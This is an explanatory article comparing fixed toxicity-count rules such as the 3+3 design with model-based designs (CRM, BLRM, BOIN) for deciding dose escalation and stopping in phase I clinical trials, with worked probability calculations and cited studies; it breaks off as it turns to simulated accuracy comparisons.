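# Prespecified stopping rules versus investigator judgment in dose escalation

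## How a dose-escalation trial decides whether to go on

In a dose-escalation trial, researchers give a drug to successive small groups of people, starting with a low dose and raising it from group to group, to learn how much people can safely take. Most such trials are in phase I, the earliest stage of testing in humans, and many test a drug that nobody has taken before. The researchers set out the planned doses in advance in a document called the protocol, but they cannot know in advance how the drug will affect the people who take it. So after each group, someone has to decide whether the next group gets a higher dose, the same dose, a lower dose or none at all.

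Suppose that three people have taken the third dose level in a trial. Two feel well, but the other is in intensive care with liver failure, and three more people are ready to start. The liver failure may be the first sign that the drug is dangerous at this dose, or the patient's disease may have caused it. One case among three people is weak evidence of the true risk. A group of three would contain exactly one such reaction about 42 percent of the time if the true risk were 25 percent, and about 38 percent of the time if it were 50 percent. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.8 to 90.6 percent for the true rate after one case among three people, and the interval is still 4.3 to 77.7 percent after two cases among six.

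### Cohorts, grades and the maximum tolerated dose

Trialists call each group a cohort. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the drug caused it. Deciding whether the drug caused it is called attribution. Staff also grade each event for severity. Most cancer trials use the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events, in which grade 1 is mild, 2 moderate, 3 severe, 4 life-threatening and 5 death.

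"Severe" and "serious" mean different things in this field, and many rules depend on the difference. Severity is the intensity of an event, while seriousness depends on its consequences. An event is serious if it is fatal or life-threatening, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. For example, a grade 3 headache that passes at home is severe but not serious, and a moderate faint is serious if it leads to a hospital admission.

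A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is an adverse event that the protocol defines as severe enough to count against a dose. It is usually grade 3 or above, but Brock, Homer and colleagues (2021), in *Is more better?*, point out that trials share no standard definition. Each team writes its own to suit the disease and the side effects it expects, and applies it at every dose. The same abnormal blood test can therefore be a DLT in one trial and not in another.

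Teams also count DLTs only within a fixed observation window, commonly the first cycle of treatment. A longer window catches more of the late harm that newer cancer drugs can cause, but it may keep the next patients waiting. Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, note that new participants often arrive before earlier ones have finished their follow-up. The kidney-cancer trial in *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab* had a nine-week window. Its investigators used a statistical design that let them choose a dose for new patients while earlier ones were still under observation, by predicting the missing outcomes from the follow-up time that remained.

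Dose escalation in oncology usually aims to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the highest dose with an acceptable DLT rate under the trial's design. Some designs specify a target toxicity rate, often between 20 and 33 percent. The sitravatinib team set it at 30 percent. At a dose with exactly that rate, about two-thirds of three-patient cohorts would have at least one DLT.

Traditional designs aim for the highest tolerable dose because they were developed for chemotherapy, which damages tumors and healthy tissue alike, so toxicity is a sign that the drug is probably also acting on the cancer. If more drug always means more benefit, the highest tolerable dose is also the most effective one. Brock and colleagues tested this assumption on results from 115 papers on cancer trials. They found that toxicity generally rose with dose, but found very little evidence that tumor response did. Their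 best-known example is pembrolizumab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumors. In a trial with about 345 lung-cancer patients on each of two doses, survival was very similar at 2 and at 10 milligrams per kilogram. Where benefit levels off in this way, raising the dose further adds only risk, and the case for continuing to escalate is weaker than traditional designs imply.

### Cancer patients and healthy volunteers

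Dose-escalation trials in cancer traditionally enroll people with late-stage disease for whom other treatments have failed. Too low a dose can also harm these patients, because they may spend some of their remaining time on a drug that has no chance of working. Healthy volunteers have no illness for the drug to treat, so no medical benefit can offset an injury.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, which covers first-in-human and other early trials, calls a search for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) inappropriate in healthy volunteers. Their exposure should generally stay within the range where researchers expect the drug to have its intended effect. Dosing must stop if one volunteer has a serious reaction that is at least possibly related to the drug, or if two in the same cohort have severe ones. Under these rules, a cancer trial seeking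 the MTD would often stop just as it approached that dose.

The two kinds of trial also differ in ways that are harder to defend. An inspector at the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wrote in the agency's *Dose Escalation* (2018) that healthy-volunteer trials have long made the decision thoroughly and kept good records, while multi-center patient trials often have not, even under the same sponsor. Part of the reason is that a healthy-volunteer trial used to take place in one specialized unit, where a single physician knew every participant and held all the data. Patient trials were spread over many hospitals, whose specialists relied on the sponsor for expertise in the drug.

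### Choosing a dose, halting a trial, withdrawing a participant

People use the phrase "stopping rule" loosely, and it can cover three decisions that are better kept apart.

The team applies an escalation rule after every cohort, including uneventful ones, and the result is usually a dose for the next cohort. A stopping rule, in the strict sense, is a condition under which dosing or escalation must halt, and it may never be met. A withdrawal rule determines whether one participant should take any more of the drug, a decision that may be needed within hours.

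In the example of the failing liver, the sick patient would get no more of the drug. The other two might continue their second week of treatment. The next three patients might receive the same dose rather than a higher one, as the widely used 3+3 design would prescribe, and the trial would go on. If the patient died, a stopping rule might suspend the whole trial.

Coates, Täubel and Lorch (2018), in *Practical risk management in early phase clinical trials*, set out an order for these decisions at a London unit that runs such trials. The physician decides first about the affected participant, then about the rest of that cohort, and then about higher doses and the study as a whole. Their template counts people rather than events, because three complaints from one person are weaker evidence of a pattern than one complaint from each of three people. For moderate reactions, the trigger is three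 people with reactions in the same organ system, or four people overall. They leave an experienced clinician to judge whether a reaction is reversible, which they found hard to define in advance.

A halt does not always end a trial. EMA wants the protocol to specify whether each stop is final or temporary. A team may restart without formal approval only if the outcome of its review falls within conditions already set out in the protocol. Otherwise it needs a protocol amendment, a formal change to the approved plan. *Safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics, and immunogenicity of an anti-SARS-CoV-2 monoclonal antibody HFB30132A* describes a trial that enrolled 20 healthy adults and had a rule for a temporary stop. Escalation would pause if two or more people had grade 3 events that the investigator or the sponsor thought were related to the drug, apart from manageable infusion reactions. The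 rule then required a committee to find out who had received the drug and who had received the placebo, and to decide whether to continue.

A trial can end for reasons other than toxicity. In the *Acute High Dose Melatonin for Encephalopathy of the Newborn (ACUMEN) Study*, the investigators review safety after the first baby at each dose, after each cohort of three and after any suspected dose-limiting event. They also have a separate list of reasons to terminate the study, one of which is that a better treatment becomes available for the same babies.

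### The people who decide and what they stand to lose

The sponsor is the company or institution responsible for the trial and usually pays for it. It may hand any or all of its tasks to a contract research organization (CRO), a firm that runs trials for others. *Phase 1 clinical trial setup*, a guide from the non-profit antibiotic developer GARDP, advises sponsors who do so to keep their own clinical pharmacologist to represent their interests. The investigator is the physician responsible for the participants at a trial site.

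These parties usually meet in a safety review committee, which makes or advises on each dose decision. *Designing integrated early-phase protocols to reduce substantial modifications* (Schultz-Heienbrok, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a German consensus paper on trials outside oncology, lists the typical members as the principal investigator and representatives of the sponsor, with outside experts as a possible addition. EMA asks sponsors of early trials to consider independent members and to record how each member is connected to the sponsor, but it does not insist on an independent committee. The regulator and the ethics committee, which reviews the trial on behalf of participants, approve the protocol beforehand but do not normally attend the dose meetings. They hear about the trial again when the sponsor reports an unexpected serious reaction or wants an amendment.

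An investigator has strong reasons for caution. European law makes a qualified doctor responsible for participants' medical care, and the MHRA warns that a British investigator who never checked the data behind a dose decision could lose the legal defense of due diligence and face prosecution. The investigator also has reasons to continue, because a patient may have no other treatment left and the site loses income and publications if the trial closes. A CRO has conflicting incentives too. It earns its fee by running the trial and hopes for more work from the same client, but a death in its unit could lose it the trust of every client. Regulators and ethics committees have no money at stake, but they can expect much more blame if a participant dies than if a useful drug arrives a year late.

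The sponsor has mixed interests, but some of its reasons to go on are obvious. A trial that stops early may yield no dose to take into phase II, where researchers first look properly for benefit, and restarting under an amendment takes time. Jaki, Burdon and colleagues (2023), in *Early phase clinical trials in oncology*, describe an industry with two decades of falling productivity and high attrition among its drugs, which makes each surviving candidate more valuable. A halt can threaten the survival of a small company with a single drug.

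A sponsor has good reason to want the truth about a plainly dangerous drug. Such a drug will probably fail eventually, and failure in a later trial with hundreds of patients costs far more than stopping early. A death can also lead to lawsuits and halt every other trial of the drug. A large firm with several candidates may be glad of an early reason to drop one. But a sponsor's interest in continuing is likely to matter most in doubtful cases, such as a single liver failure that could have another cause.

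The sponsor also tends to control the information. In a trial with many sites, no single investigator can verify all the data, and the sponsor or its CRO prepares the listings the committee works from. MHRA inspectors have found listings that lacked serious adverse events and important laboratory results, and the agency reports that such faults have let escalation proceed when it should have stopped. It also cites an American gene-therapy trial in which a patient died in 1999, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the sponsor had failed to report serious side effects in earlier patients.

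### Four answers, and where they part

Supporters of fixed toxicity counts think the next dose should depend on a tally of dose-limiting toxicities, which anyone can check and which is hard to manipulate. Supporters of statistical models would base it on an estimate of the risk at each dose, using data from all the patients so far. Supporters of clinical judgment would leave the decision to experienced physicians, since no one writing a protocol can foresee every event that matters. Others favor a combined arrangement in which a rule or model sets an upper limit and a committee decides within it. The committee would have caution-only discretion, meaning it could be more cautious than the rule but never less.

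The dispute is partly about statistics, specifically how often each method finds the right dose, and partly about conduct. A rule protects participants only if the team follows it, so it matters how often teams override their rules, and in which direction. Counts and models both depend on someone first classifying an event as a DLT, so that person influences the result under either system. The four camps also disagree about which arrangement would best withstand pressure from a sponsor that badly wanted to start the next cohort.

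### How common each design is

Surveys of practice classify trials by their escalation method, and nearly all of the good surveys cover oncology. They distinguish rule-based designs, chiefly the 3+3, from model-based designs, in which a statistician refits a curve of dose against toxicity as results arrive. Model-assisted designs, such as the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), fall between the two. A statistician does the statistical work beforehand, and the team follows the resulting table.

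The 3+3 design was once nearly universal. Jaki, Clive and Weir cite a figure of 96.7 percent for trials published in 2007 and 2008. In *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) reviewed 256 trials published from 2020 to 2022. Of those that escalated doses, about 74 percent used the traditional 3+3 and about 10 percent used model-based designs. Companies and universities did not differ significantly in their choice of design. Roughly half of the escalation trials ended without reaching a maximum tolerated dose.

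Newer figures show a sharp change, at least in industry. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of company-sponsored protocols from 2021 to 2024 in which the 3+3 accounted for 40 percent and BOIN for 32 percent. According to a post by a co-author of that study in OncoDaily's *Vivek Subbiah*, the sample was 367 trials, and the share using Bayesian designs, the statistical family that includes BOIN, rose from 48 to 75 percent over the period.

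Differences in timing and setting may help explain the gap between the two sets of numbers. A paper published in 2021 may describe a trial that began years earlier, while a protocol from 2024 reflects a choice made around that time. The newer study also comes from the Sarah Cannon Research Institute, which runs a large network of phase I trials, according to Targeted Oncology's *A Review of Early-Phase Trial Design in the Era of Project Optimus* (2025). Its sample may not resemble trials at a university hospital. Riviere and colleagues also cite a review of protocols from 2017 to 2023 in which model-based and model-assisted designs together made up only 19 percent.

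The timing suggests that regulators contributed to the shift. In 2021 the FDA declared BOIN fit for the purpose of finding an MTD and launched Project Optimus, a campaign to make cancer-drug developers look beyond the MTD when they choose a dose. Riviere and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because easy-to-use BOIN software was also available, and nobody can separate the two influences. Even in the company protocols, the 3+3 was still the most common single design over the four years combined.

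## The case for fixed toxicity counts: the 3+3 design

The 3+3 design reduces each dose decision to a count of DLTs among three or six people.

### The rule, step by step

The team sets the dose levels in advance and treats three patients at the lowest. The next step depends on how many of the three have a DLT within the observation window.

- **None of three:** the next three patients get the next higher dose.
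- **One of three:** three more patients get the same dose. If none of them has a DLT, the count is one of six and the team escalates. If any of them does, the count is at least two of six and the dose is too toxic.
- **Two or three of three:** the dose is too toxic.

After finding a dose too toxic, the team goes down one level. If only three people have taken that lower dose, three more take it. The MTD is the highest dose at which six people have had no more than one DLT between them. If even the lowest dose is too toxic, the team may close the trial or try a fraction of the starting dose.

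*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes a stomach-cancer trial that followed this pattern. Every patient received the same dose of docetaxel, and the investigators raised the dose of a second drug, 5-fluorouracil, in steps of 250 milligrams per square meter per day. The first DLT came at the second level, 500 milligrams. Three more patients took that dose without a DLT, so the team moved up to 750, where two patients had DLTs. The team then stopped escalating and recommended 500. Six patients had already taken that dose, so the team didn't need to test it in more.

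### Origins and variants

The 3+3 design grew out of the need to find a dose in people without overshooting it. In mice, experimenters can raise and lower the dose until they find the right one, overshooting along the way. Schneiderman argued in *Mouse to Man*, a 1967 paper from the US National Cancer Institute, that this was unethical in people and that researchers had to approach the right dose slowly from below. He discussed a series of shrinking steps derived from the Fibonacci numbers. Trialists later adopted a modified version in which the dose rises by 100 percent, then 67, 50 and 40 percent, and then 33 percent at each further step. Schneiderman left open how many patients each step needed.

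Jaki and colleagues trace the earliest source for the "three, then perhaps three more" rule to a book chapter from a clinical pharmacology course in Brussels in 1972. Statisticians usually cite the version in Storer's *Design and Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trials* (1989), which described existing practice and called its development "largely ad hoc." In Storer's account of the traditional design, the team treats three more patients if any of the first three has a DLT, even if two or all three do. Two DLTs already rule out escalation, so the extra patients cannot change the decision in those cases, and most later versions therefore stop after two DLTs.

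Versions of the 3+3 design still differ in other ways, and none is canonical, according to a 1994 description quoted in *An Executable Specification of Oncology Dose-Escalation Protocols with Prolog* (Norris and Triska, 2024). When a dose fails, some teams name the previous dose as the MTD even if only three people have taken it, while more teams require six. A protocol that says only "3+3" doesn't specify which rule applies.

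Statisticians have also generalized the rule to "A+B" designs, with A patients in the first group and B in the second. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) compares several of them. In one 4+4 design, the team can escalate with up to two DLTs among eight people. A 3+3+3 design adds a third group when two of six people have had a DLT, and allows escalation at two of nine. Accelerated titration treats one patient per dose until the first DLT and then switches to the 3+3, so fewer people receive the lowest doses. The rolling six, first proposed for trials in children, lets up to six patients enter a dose level without waiting for the first three to finish. Yin and colleagues found 141 published trials that used one of six designs for late or incomplete toxicity data, and 76 of them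 used the rolling six.

### How often a team escalates past a given dose

The rule is simple enough for an exact calculation of its behavior at a single dose. Let p be the true probability that a patient has a DLT at that dose, and suppose that one patient's outcome does not affect another's. The team can escalate by two routes. All three patients in the first cohort may escape a DLT, which has probability (1−p)³. Alternatively, exactly one of them has a DLT, with probability 3p(1−p)², since it could be any of the three, and then the next three all escape, with probability (1−p)³. Both routes cannot happen in the same trial, so the probabilities add:

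P(escalate) = (1−p)³ + 3p(1−p)² × (1−p)³

| True DLT probability | Escalate after 0 of 3 | Escalate after 1 of 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.9% | 17.7% | 90.6% |
| 0.2 | 51.2% | 19.7% | 70.9% |
| 0.3 | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49.4% |
| 0.4 | 21.6% | 9.3% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 1.8% | 8.2% |

The probability of escalating falls only gradually as the dose becomes more toxic. A team will escalate past a dose that harms half of patients about one time in six, and will stop at a dose that harms only a tenth of them about one time in eleven. At a true toxicity rate of 30 percent, which some trials choose as their target, the team is about equally likely to escalate or stop.

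The cause is the small number of patients, and no other rule could distinguish sharply between these doses with the same three to six patients. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, points out that one extra DLT among six patients reverses the decision. The evidence in the two cases is nearly the same. After one DLT in six, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4 to 64 percent, and most of that range lies inside the interval for two in six.

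A team has to clear each dose before it reaches the next, so the chances of escalating multiply across a trial. If three successive doses have true DLT rates of 30, 40 and 50 percent, the chance of escalating past all three is under 3 percent, which is stronger protection than the table alone suggests. But the same multiplication can also stop a trial of a fairly safe drug early. If five successive doses each have a true rate of 10 percent, the team has a 39 percent chance of halting before it has cleared them all.

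Hather and Mackey (2008), in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design*, calculated the maximum chance that the 3+3 selects an MTD that is too toxic. They assumed the least favorable case, in which the lower doses cause no DLTs and every dose from some point upward has the same unacceptable DLT rate. If a rate of 25 percent is unacceptable, the chance is at most 57 percent. Their formula gives a maximum of about 35 percent if the unacceptable rate is 35 percent, and 12 percent if it is 50 percent. A variant that escalates faster at first by treating single patients raises the maximum for the 25 percent rate from 57 to 74 percent.

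### A decision that anyone can check

Supporters of the 3+3 can accept all of these numbers and still argue that a dose rule has to work in a busy hospital, among people with different interests, and that a rule everyone can apply may protect patients better than a more accurate one that few people understand.

The 3+3 rule takes no software, no statistician and, as Burnett and colleagues acknowledge, no time to design. Hather and Mackey add that it does not depend on an assumed curve of toxicity against dose, which could be wrong for a drug that nobody has taken before.

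Checking that a team followed the rule is just as easy. A physician at another site, an ethics committee member or an inspector five years later needs only the number of patients treated at the dose and the number of DLTs among them. If a team escalated after two DLTs in six patients, it broke the rule, and nobody has to rerun an analysis to show it. Because there is no statistical setting to adjust, a sponsor that wants a different answer would have to dispute whether an event was a DLT, and physicians can at least follow that argument.

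People can also check the rule before the trial starts. Norris and Triska wrote the 3+3 as a short computer program and listed all 46 courses that a trial with two dose levels could take, few enough to read one by one. They also used the program to confirm, in under ten minutes, that in trials with up to eight doses, a team following the rule never recommends a dose at or above one with two recorded DLTs. The rule also limits DLTs to four at any one dose, so an ethics committee can know the worst permitted outcome at each level before it approves the protocol.

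Finally, the rule is cautious. The team starts low, climbs one level at a time, treats no more than six people at a dose during escalation and does not return to a dose that has failed. Storer calculated the share of patients that each of several designs would place on doses toxic to more than half of the people who take them. He used the traditional design as the benchmark for caution and found several alternatives nearly as cautious. *Evolving or immutable*, an analysis of phase I trials in solid tumors, lists low rates of treatment-related death among the advantages of the 3+3.

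That safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. For decades almost every cancer trial used the 3+3, so there was little to compare it with, and low starting doses and attentive physicians must have prevented some deaths under any rule. Li and colleagues write that the design has functioned well in the real world, but their survey did not measure whether the trials had found the right dose. The design's caution also has a drawback for people with advanced cancer, who may receive doses too low to help them. *TWICEBEE* (2026), which proposes a rival design, gives this tendency as a reason the field has been moving away from the 3+3.

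Ease of checking is a sound argument for the 3+3, but it also supports other designs. Cui shows that BOIN's decisions also fit on a printed card, which a nurse can read as easily as the 3+3 rule. The 3+3 still stands out for being familiar and leaving the team almost nothing to choose. Burnett and colleagues consider even the lack of choices a danger, because a team that doesn't need a statistician may never consult one. They report that statisticians overwhelmingly agree that better designs exist, though this judgment rests largely on simulated trials.

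### Data from other doses

Critics object first that the rule ignores useful information. Suppose one of six patients had a DLT at the third dose and none of three had one at the fourth. The team escalates to the fifth, as it would if no patient had had a DLT at any dose. Jaki and colleagues conclude that a team using such a rule cannot learn about a dose from the doses above and below it.

Hather and Mackey compared the final MTD from the 3+3 design with the result of isotonic regression, a method that estimates the DLT rates at all doses together and assumes only that toxicity never falls as the dose rises. When a 3+3 trial ends, the observed DLT rate is at most one in six at every dose up to the MTD and at least one in three at every higher dose tried. Because the rates on either side of the MTD are already in the right order, the regression picks the same dose for any target from one-sixth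 up to just under one-third. The final choice is therefore consistent with all the data. The result does not cover the decisions made during the trial, which determine which patients get which dose.

In practice, according to *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials*, clinicians who use the 3+3 often also consider results at lower doses and their experience in earlier trials when they choose the next dose. This probably improves their decisions, but it weakens the argument that 3+3 decisions can be checked, because an outsider can no longer reconstruct them from the toxicity count.

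### A target that nobody states

The 3+3 also has no target toxicity rate, and Storer found nothing in the design that would make it stop near any particular rate. Clinicians generally believe it finds a dose at which between 17 and 33 percent of patients would have a DLT, but Hather and Mackey explain that the true figure depends on how steeply toxicity rises with dose, which the trial is supposed to find out. They cite one estimate of 19 to 29 percent across three dose-toxicity curves and another of 23 to 28 percent from 22 actual trials. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues estimate a rate of about 17 percent for the version in which the team can return to a lower dose.

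A defender of the 3+3 design can reply that these figures are fairly close, and that a team content with a toxicity rate of around 20 percent gets roughly that without arguing about it. This seems fair for many chemotherapy trials. But the design doesn't help a team that can justify 30 percent for a deadly cancer, or one that wants 10 percent for a milder disease, because it has no target rate to adjust.

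Storer suggested using the design only to collect data, and then estimating the MTD by fitting a curve to the results. With the traditional 3+3, the fit gave a usable answer in only 31 percent of his simulated trials when toxicity rose steeply with dose, and in 47 percent under conditions he thought more typical. The trials were too small and stopped too soon to show the shape of the curve.

### When four patients turn up

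The third objection is that patients are not always enrolled in threes. A team may enroll a fourth patient in case one drops out during the observation window, and then all four complete it. If one of the four has a DLT, the rule for "one of three" does not strictly apply. If the team treats three more anyway and one of them has a DLT, the count is two of seven, or 29 percent. The 3+3 permits escalation at 17 percent and forbids it at 33 percent, but has no rule for rates in between. The 4+4 design above does not settle the question either, since it permits escalation at two of eight, or 25 percent. Someone then has to use judgment with the result already known, which a fixed count was meant to prevent.

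Defenders can answer that a protocol could cover these cases in advance. Norris and Triska extended their program to cohorts of one, two or three by changing a single line, and argue that letting patients enter singly or in pairs can lead to an earlier decision to lower the dose. Their version still stops at six patients per dose, so it does not cover the team with seven. *The i3+3 Design for Phase I Clinical Trials* (2019) replaces the fixed counts with simple rules based on an interval of acceptable toxicity, and running the trial still requires no software. In *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design*, Yuan, Hess and colleagues count being able to choose both the cohort size and the target rate as an advantage of BOIN over the 3+3. The practical importance of this gap in the 3+3 depends on how often cohorts depart from the planned size, and trial records show that they often do.

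## The case for statistical models: CRM, BLRM and BOIN

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* that about a quarter of the cohorts in 45 published cancer trials had more or fewer patients than planned. A team using a statistical design can still choose the next dose in such cases, because it compares an estimated DLT rate with a target and can estimate that rate whether it has four, six or seven patients. The continual reassessment method (CRM) and the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM) fit a curve through the results at every dose, while BOIN uses only the results at the current dose.

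### The continual reassessment method

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher published the CRM in 1990. The team begins by writing down a target toxicity rate and its best guess of the DLT probability at each dose. Trialists call the list of guesses the skeleton. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, give several curves that a team can build on it. The simplest is the power model:

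DLT probability at dose i = sᵢ^exp(β)

Here sᵢ is the guess for dose i, and β is a single unknown number. If β is zero, the exponent is 1 and the guesses are right. A negative β gives an exponent below 1, which means every dose is more toxic than the team guessed, and a positive β means every dose is less toxic. Because β shifts the whole curve, a DLT at one dose changes the estimates at all the others.

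Before the trial, the statistician gives each possible value of β a prior probability. After each cohort, they multiply each probability by the chance of the observed results if that value were true, then rescale the products so they add up to one. Averaging the curve over these new probabilities gives an updated estimate of the DLT risk at every dose. The next cohort gets the dose whose estimate is closest to the target.

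Suppose a trial has five doses, a skeleton of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 45 percent, and a target of 30 percent. To keep the arithmetic short, let the exponent be ½, 1 or 2, each equally likely at the start. (A real trial would use a continuous range of values and a computer.) None of three patients has a DLT at the first dose, none of three at the second, and one of three at the third. If the exponent is 1, the probability of these results is

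0.95³ × 0.90³ × (3 × 0.20 × 0.80²) = 0.240

The same calculation gives 0.061 for an exponent of ½ and 0.107 for an exponent of 2. Dividing each of the three figures by their total, 0.408, gives new probabilities of 15 percent for ½, 59 percent for 1 and 26 percent for 2. The estimate for the fourth dose is then 0.15 × 55% + 0.59 × 30% + 0.26 × 9%, or about 28 percent.

| Dose | If exponent is ½ | If exponent is 1 (skeleton) | If exponent is 2 | Estimate after 1 DLT in 3 at dose 3 | Estimate after 2 DLTs in 3 at dose 3 |
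|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5% | 0.3% | 6% | 12% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 1% | 11% | 19% |
| 3 | 45% | 20% | 4% | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 55% | 30% | 9% | 28% | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 20% | 42% | 54% |

The fourth dose is closest to the target, so under the CRM the next cohort would receive it. Under the 3+3, the team would treat three more patients at the third dose. They differ because the CRM estimate also reflects the six patients who did well at lower doses and the team's guess that the third dose was fairly safe. If two of the three patients had had DLTs, the CRM estimate for the third dose would be 30 percent and the next cohort would also receive that dose, whereas under the 3+3 the team would stop using it.

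Many teams would not accept either result, so they add safety rules to the basic method. Wheeler and colleagues describe a "coherence" rule, under which the next patient cannot get a higher dose if the last one had a DLT. Another common rule is not to skip untested doses. In a leukemia trial they describe, none of the first three patients had a DLT at 0.5 milligrams per square meter per day, and the model pointed to the top dose of 6 milligrams, twelve times as much. The investigators chose 3 milligrams instead.

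### Overdose control and the BLRM

The CRM treats a dose estimated 5 points above the target as no worse than one estimated 5 points below it. Escalation with overdose control, which Babb and colleagues proposed in 1998, treats the two errors differently. *GUIP1*, a paper on dose-escalation software, explains that the team limits the probability that the next patient's dose is above the MTD. The usual limit is 25 percent.

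In the worked example, after two DLTs in three patients, the exponent ½ has a probability of 44 percent, and under that exponent the third dose has a DLT rate of 45 percent. If the team counts any rate above 35 percent as an overdose, the third dose has a 44 percent chance of being one, so the limit rules it out even though its average estimated rate is exactly on target. The second dose is still allowed because its rate is at most 32 percent under any of the three exponents.

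Companies often apply this limit within the BLRM, which has two unknown numbers where the power model has one. *Phase I dose-escalation oncology trials with sequential multiple schedules* gives the formula, in which π is the DLT probability at dose d:

log[π / (1 − π)] = log α₁ + α₂ × log(d / d*)

The reference dose d* is usually the team's advance guess at the MTD. α₁ is the odds of a DLT at that dose, and α₂ sets how steeply toxicity rises with dose. The prior for α₁ has a mean of ½, which corresponds to a DLT probability of one-third. After each cohort, the statistician calculates the probability that each dose is too low, in the target range or too high. The overdose limit removes some doses, and the recommended dose is the remaining one most likely to be in the target range.

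Rodon, Curigliano and colleagues (2018) targeted a DLT rate of 16 to 35 percent in *A Phase Ib, open-label, dose-finding study of alpelisib in combination with paclitaxel*. DLTs occurred in the only evaluable patient at 300 milligrams of alpelisib, in two of three at 250 and in two of eight at 150. The analysis supported 150 milligrams as the MTD. If both DLTs at that dose had occurred among the first six patients, the 3+3 would have ruled it out. The trial also shows how little data a model may have, since only one of the six patients who took 300 milligrams counted toward determining the MTD.

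Companies still use the BLRM in trials. In *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437*, a Pfizer cancer trial, new patients could receive a dose only if its overdose risk was below 25 percent, and the team considered laboratory and other safety data alongside the model. The trial in *BI 905711, a TRAILR2/CDH17 Bispecific Antibody, Alone or with Chemotherapy* used the same kind of model to raise the dose from 0.02 to 4.8 milligrams per kilogram. It had one patient at each of the two lowest doses and seven or eight at each of the other six, which the standard 3+3 design does not allow.

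### BOIN's two boundaries

BOIN does not fit a dose-toxicity curve during escalation. In *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials*, Liu and Yuan (2013) proposed an early version that chooses the best boundaries for a simple rule. The team escalates if the observed DLT rate at the current dose is at or below a lower boundary, de-escalates if it is above an upper boundary, and otherwise stays at the same dose.

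To find the boundaries, the statistician considers three possible values for the true DLT rate at the current dose: the target φ, at which the team should stay; a lower rate φ₁, at which it should escalate; and a higher rate φ₂, at which it should de-escalate. By default, φ₁ is 0.6φ and φ₂ is 1.4φ, so a 30 percent target gives 18 and 42 percent. The statistician assigns each of the three values a prior probability of one-third and chooses the boundaries that minimize the probability of a wrong decision.

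For the choice between escalating and staying, the question is whether the data fit φ₁ better than φ. If m of n patients have had DLTs, they fit φ₁ at least as well when

φ₁^m × (1 − φ₁)^(n−m) ≥ φ^m × (1 − φ)^(n−m)

Taking logarithms and solving for the observed rate m/n gives the escalation boundary:

m/n ≤ log[(1 − φ₁) / (1 − φ)] ÷ log[φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ))]

For a 30 percent target this is log(0.82/0.70) ÷ log(0.246/0.126), or about 0.236. The same comparison between φ and φ₂ gives the upper boundary:

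log[(1 − φ) / (1 − φ₂)] ÷ log[φ₂(1 − φ) / (φ(1 − φ₂))]

This is log(0.70/0.58) ÷ log(0.294/0.174), or about 0.3585, which published tables list as 0.358. The number of patients cancels out of both formulas, so the same two boundaries apply to a cohort of any size.

The text of Park and colleagues' paper misprints the boundaries for a 30 percent target as 0.157 and 0.238. Those are the boundaries for a 20 percent target, and the same sentence also lists them correctly for that target. A team that used them in a trial with a 30 percent target would lower the dose after one DLT in three patients, when it should keep the same dose.

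With the correct boundaries, the two designs lead to these decisions:

| DLTs / patients at the dose | Observed rate | 3+3 | BOIN, 30 percent target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/3 | 0% | Escalate | Escalate |
| 1/3 | 33% | Treat three more at this dose | Stay at this dose |
| 2/3 | 67% | Too toxic: go down for good | Go down, with a possible return |
| 3/3 | 100% | Too toxic: go down for good | Go down and exclude this dose and all higher ones |
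| 1/4 | 25% | No rule | Stay at this dose |
| 1/6 | 17% | Escalate | Escalate |
| 2/6 | 33% | Too toxic: go down for good | Stay at this dose |

The designs mostly agree after a first cohort of three. They disagree when two of six patients have DLTs. The 3+3 ends escalation, while BOIN keeps the next cohort at the same dose because 33 percent is just inside the upper boundary. BOIN also keeps the same dose when two of seven patients have DLTs, a case the 3+3 rules don't cover.

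Under a separate safety rule, the team permanently excludes a dose, and every dose above it, if at least three patients have taken it and the probability that its true DLT rate exceeds the target is above 95 percent. The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After three DLTs in three patients, the probability that the true rate is at or below a 30 percent target is 0.3⁴, or 0.008. The probability that it exceeds the target is therefore 0.99, so the team excludes the dose. After two DLTs in three patients, the probability of exceeding the target is 0.92, so the team moves to a lower dose but may return later. Three DLTs in six patients would not exclude the dose either (0.87), but four in six would (0.97). If the rule excludes the lowest dose, the trial ends.

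Yuan and colleagues use a hypothetical trial of 30 patients to show why returning to a higher dose can be useful. Two of the first three patients at the fourth dose have DLTs, so the team goes back to the third dose. When only one of eight evaluable patients at the third dose has had a DLT, the team tries the fourth dose again. The trial ends with DLTs in five of 17 evaluable patients (29 percent) at the fourth dose, and the team selects that dose as the MTD. A 3+3 trial would have selected the third dose.

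### Accuracy in simulated trials

A real trial cannot show whether it found the right dose, because nobody knows the true DLT rates. Statisticians therefore assume a set of true rates, simulate thousands of trials and count how often each design picks the correct dose.

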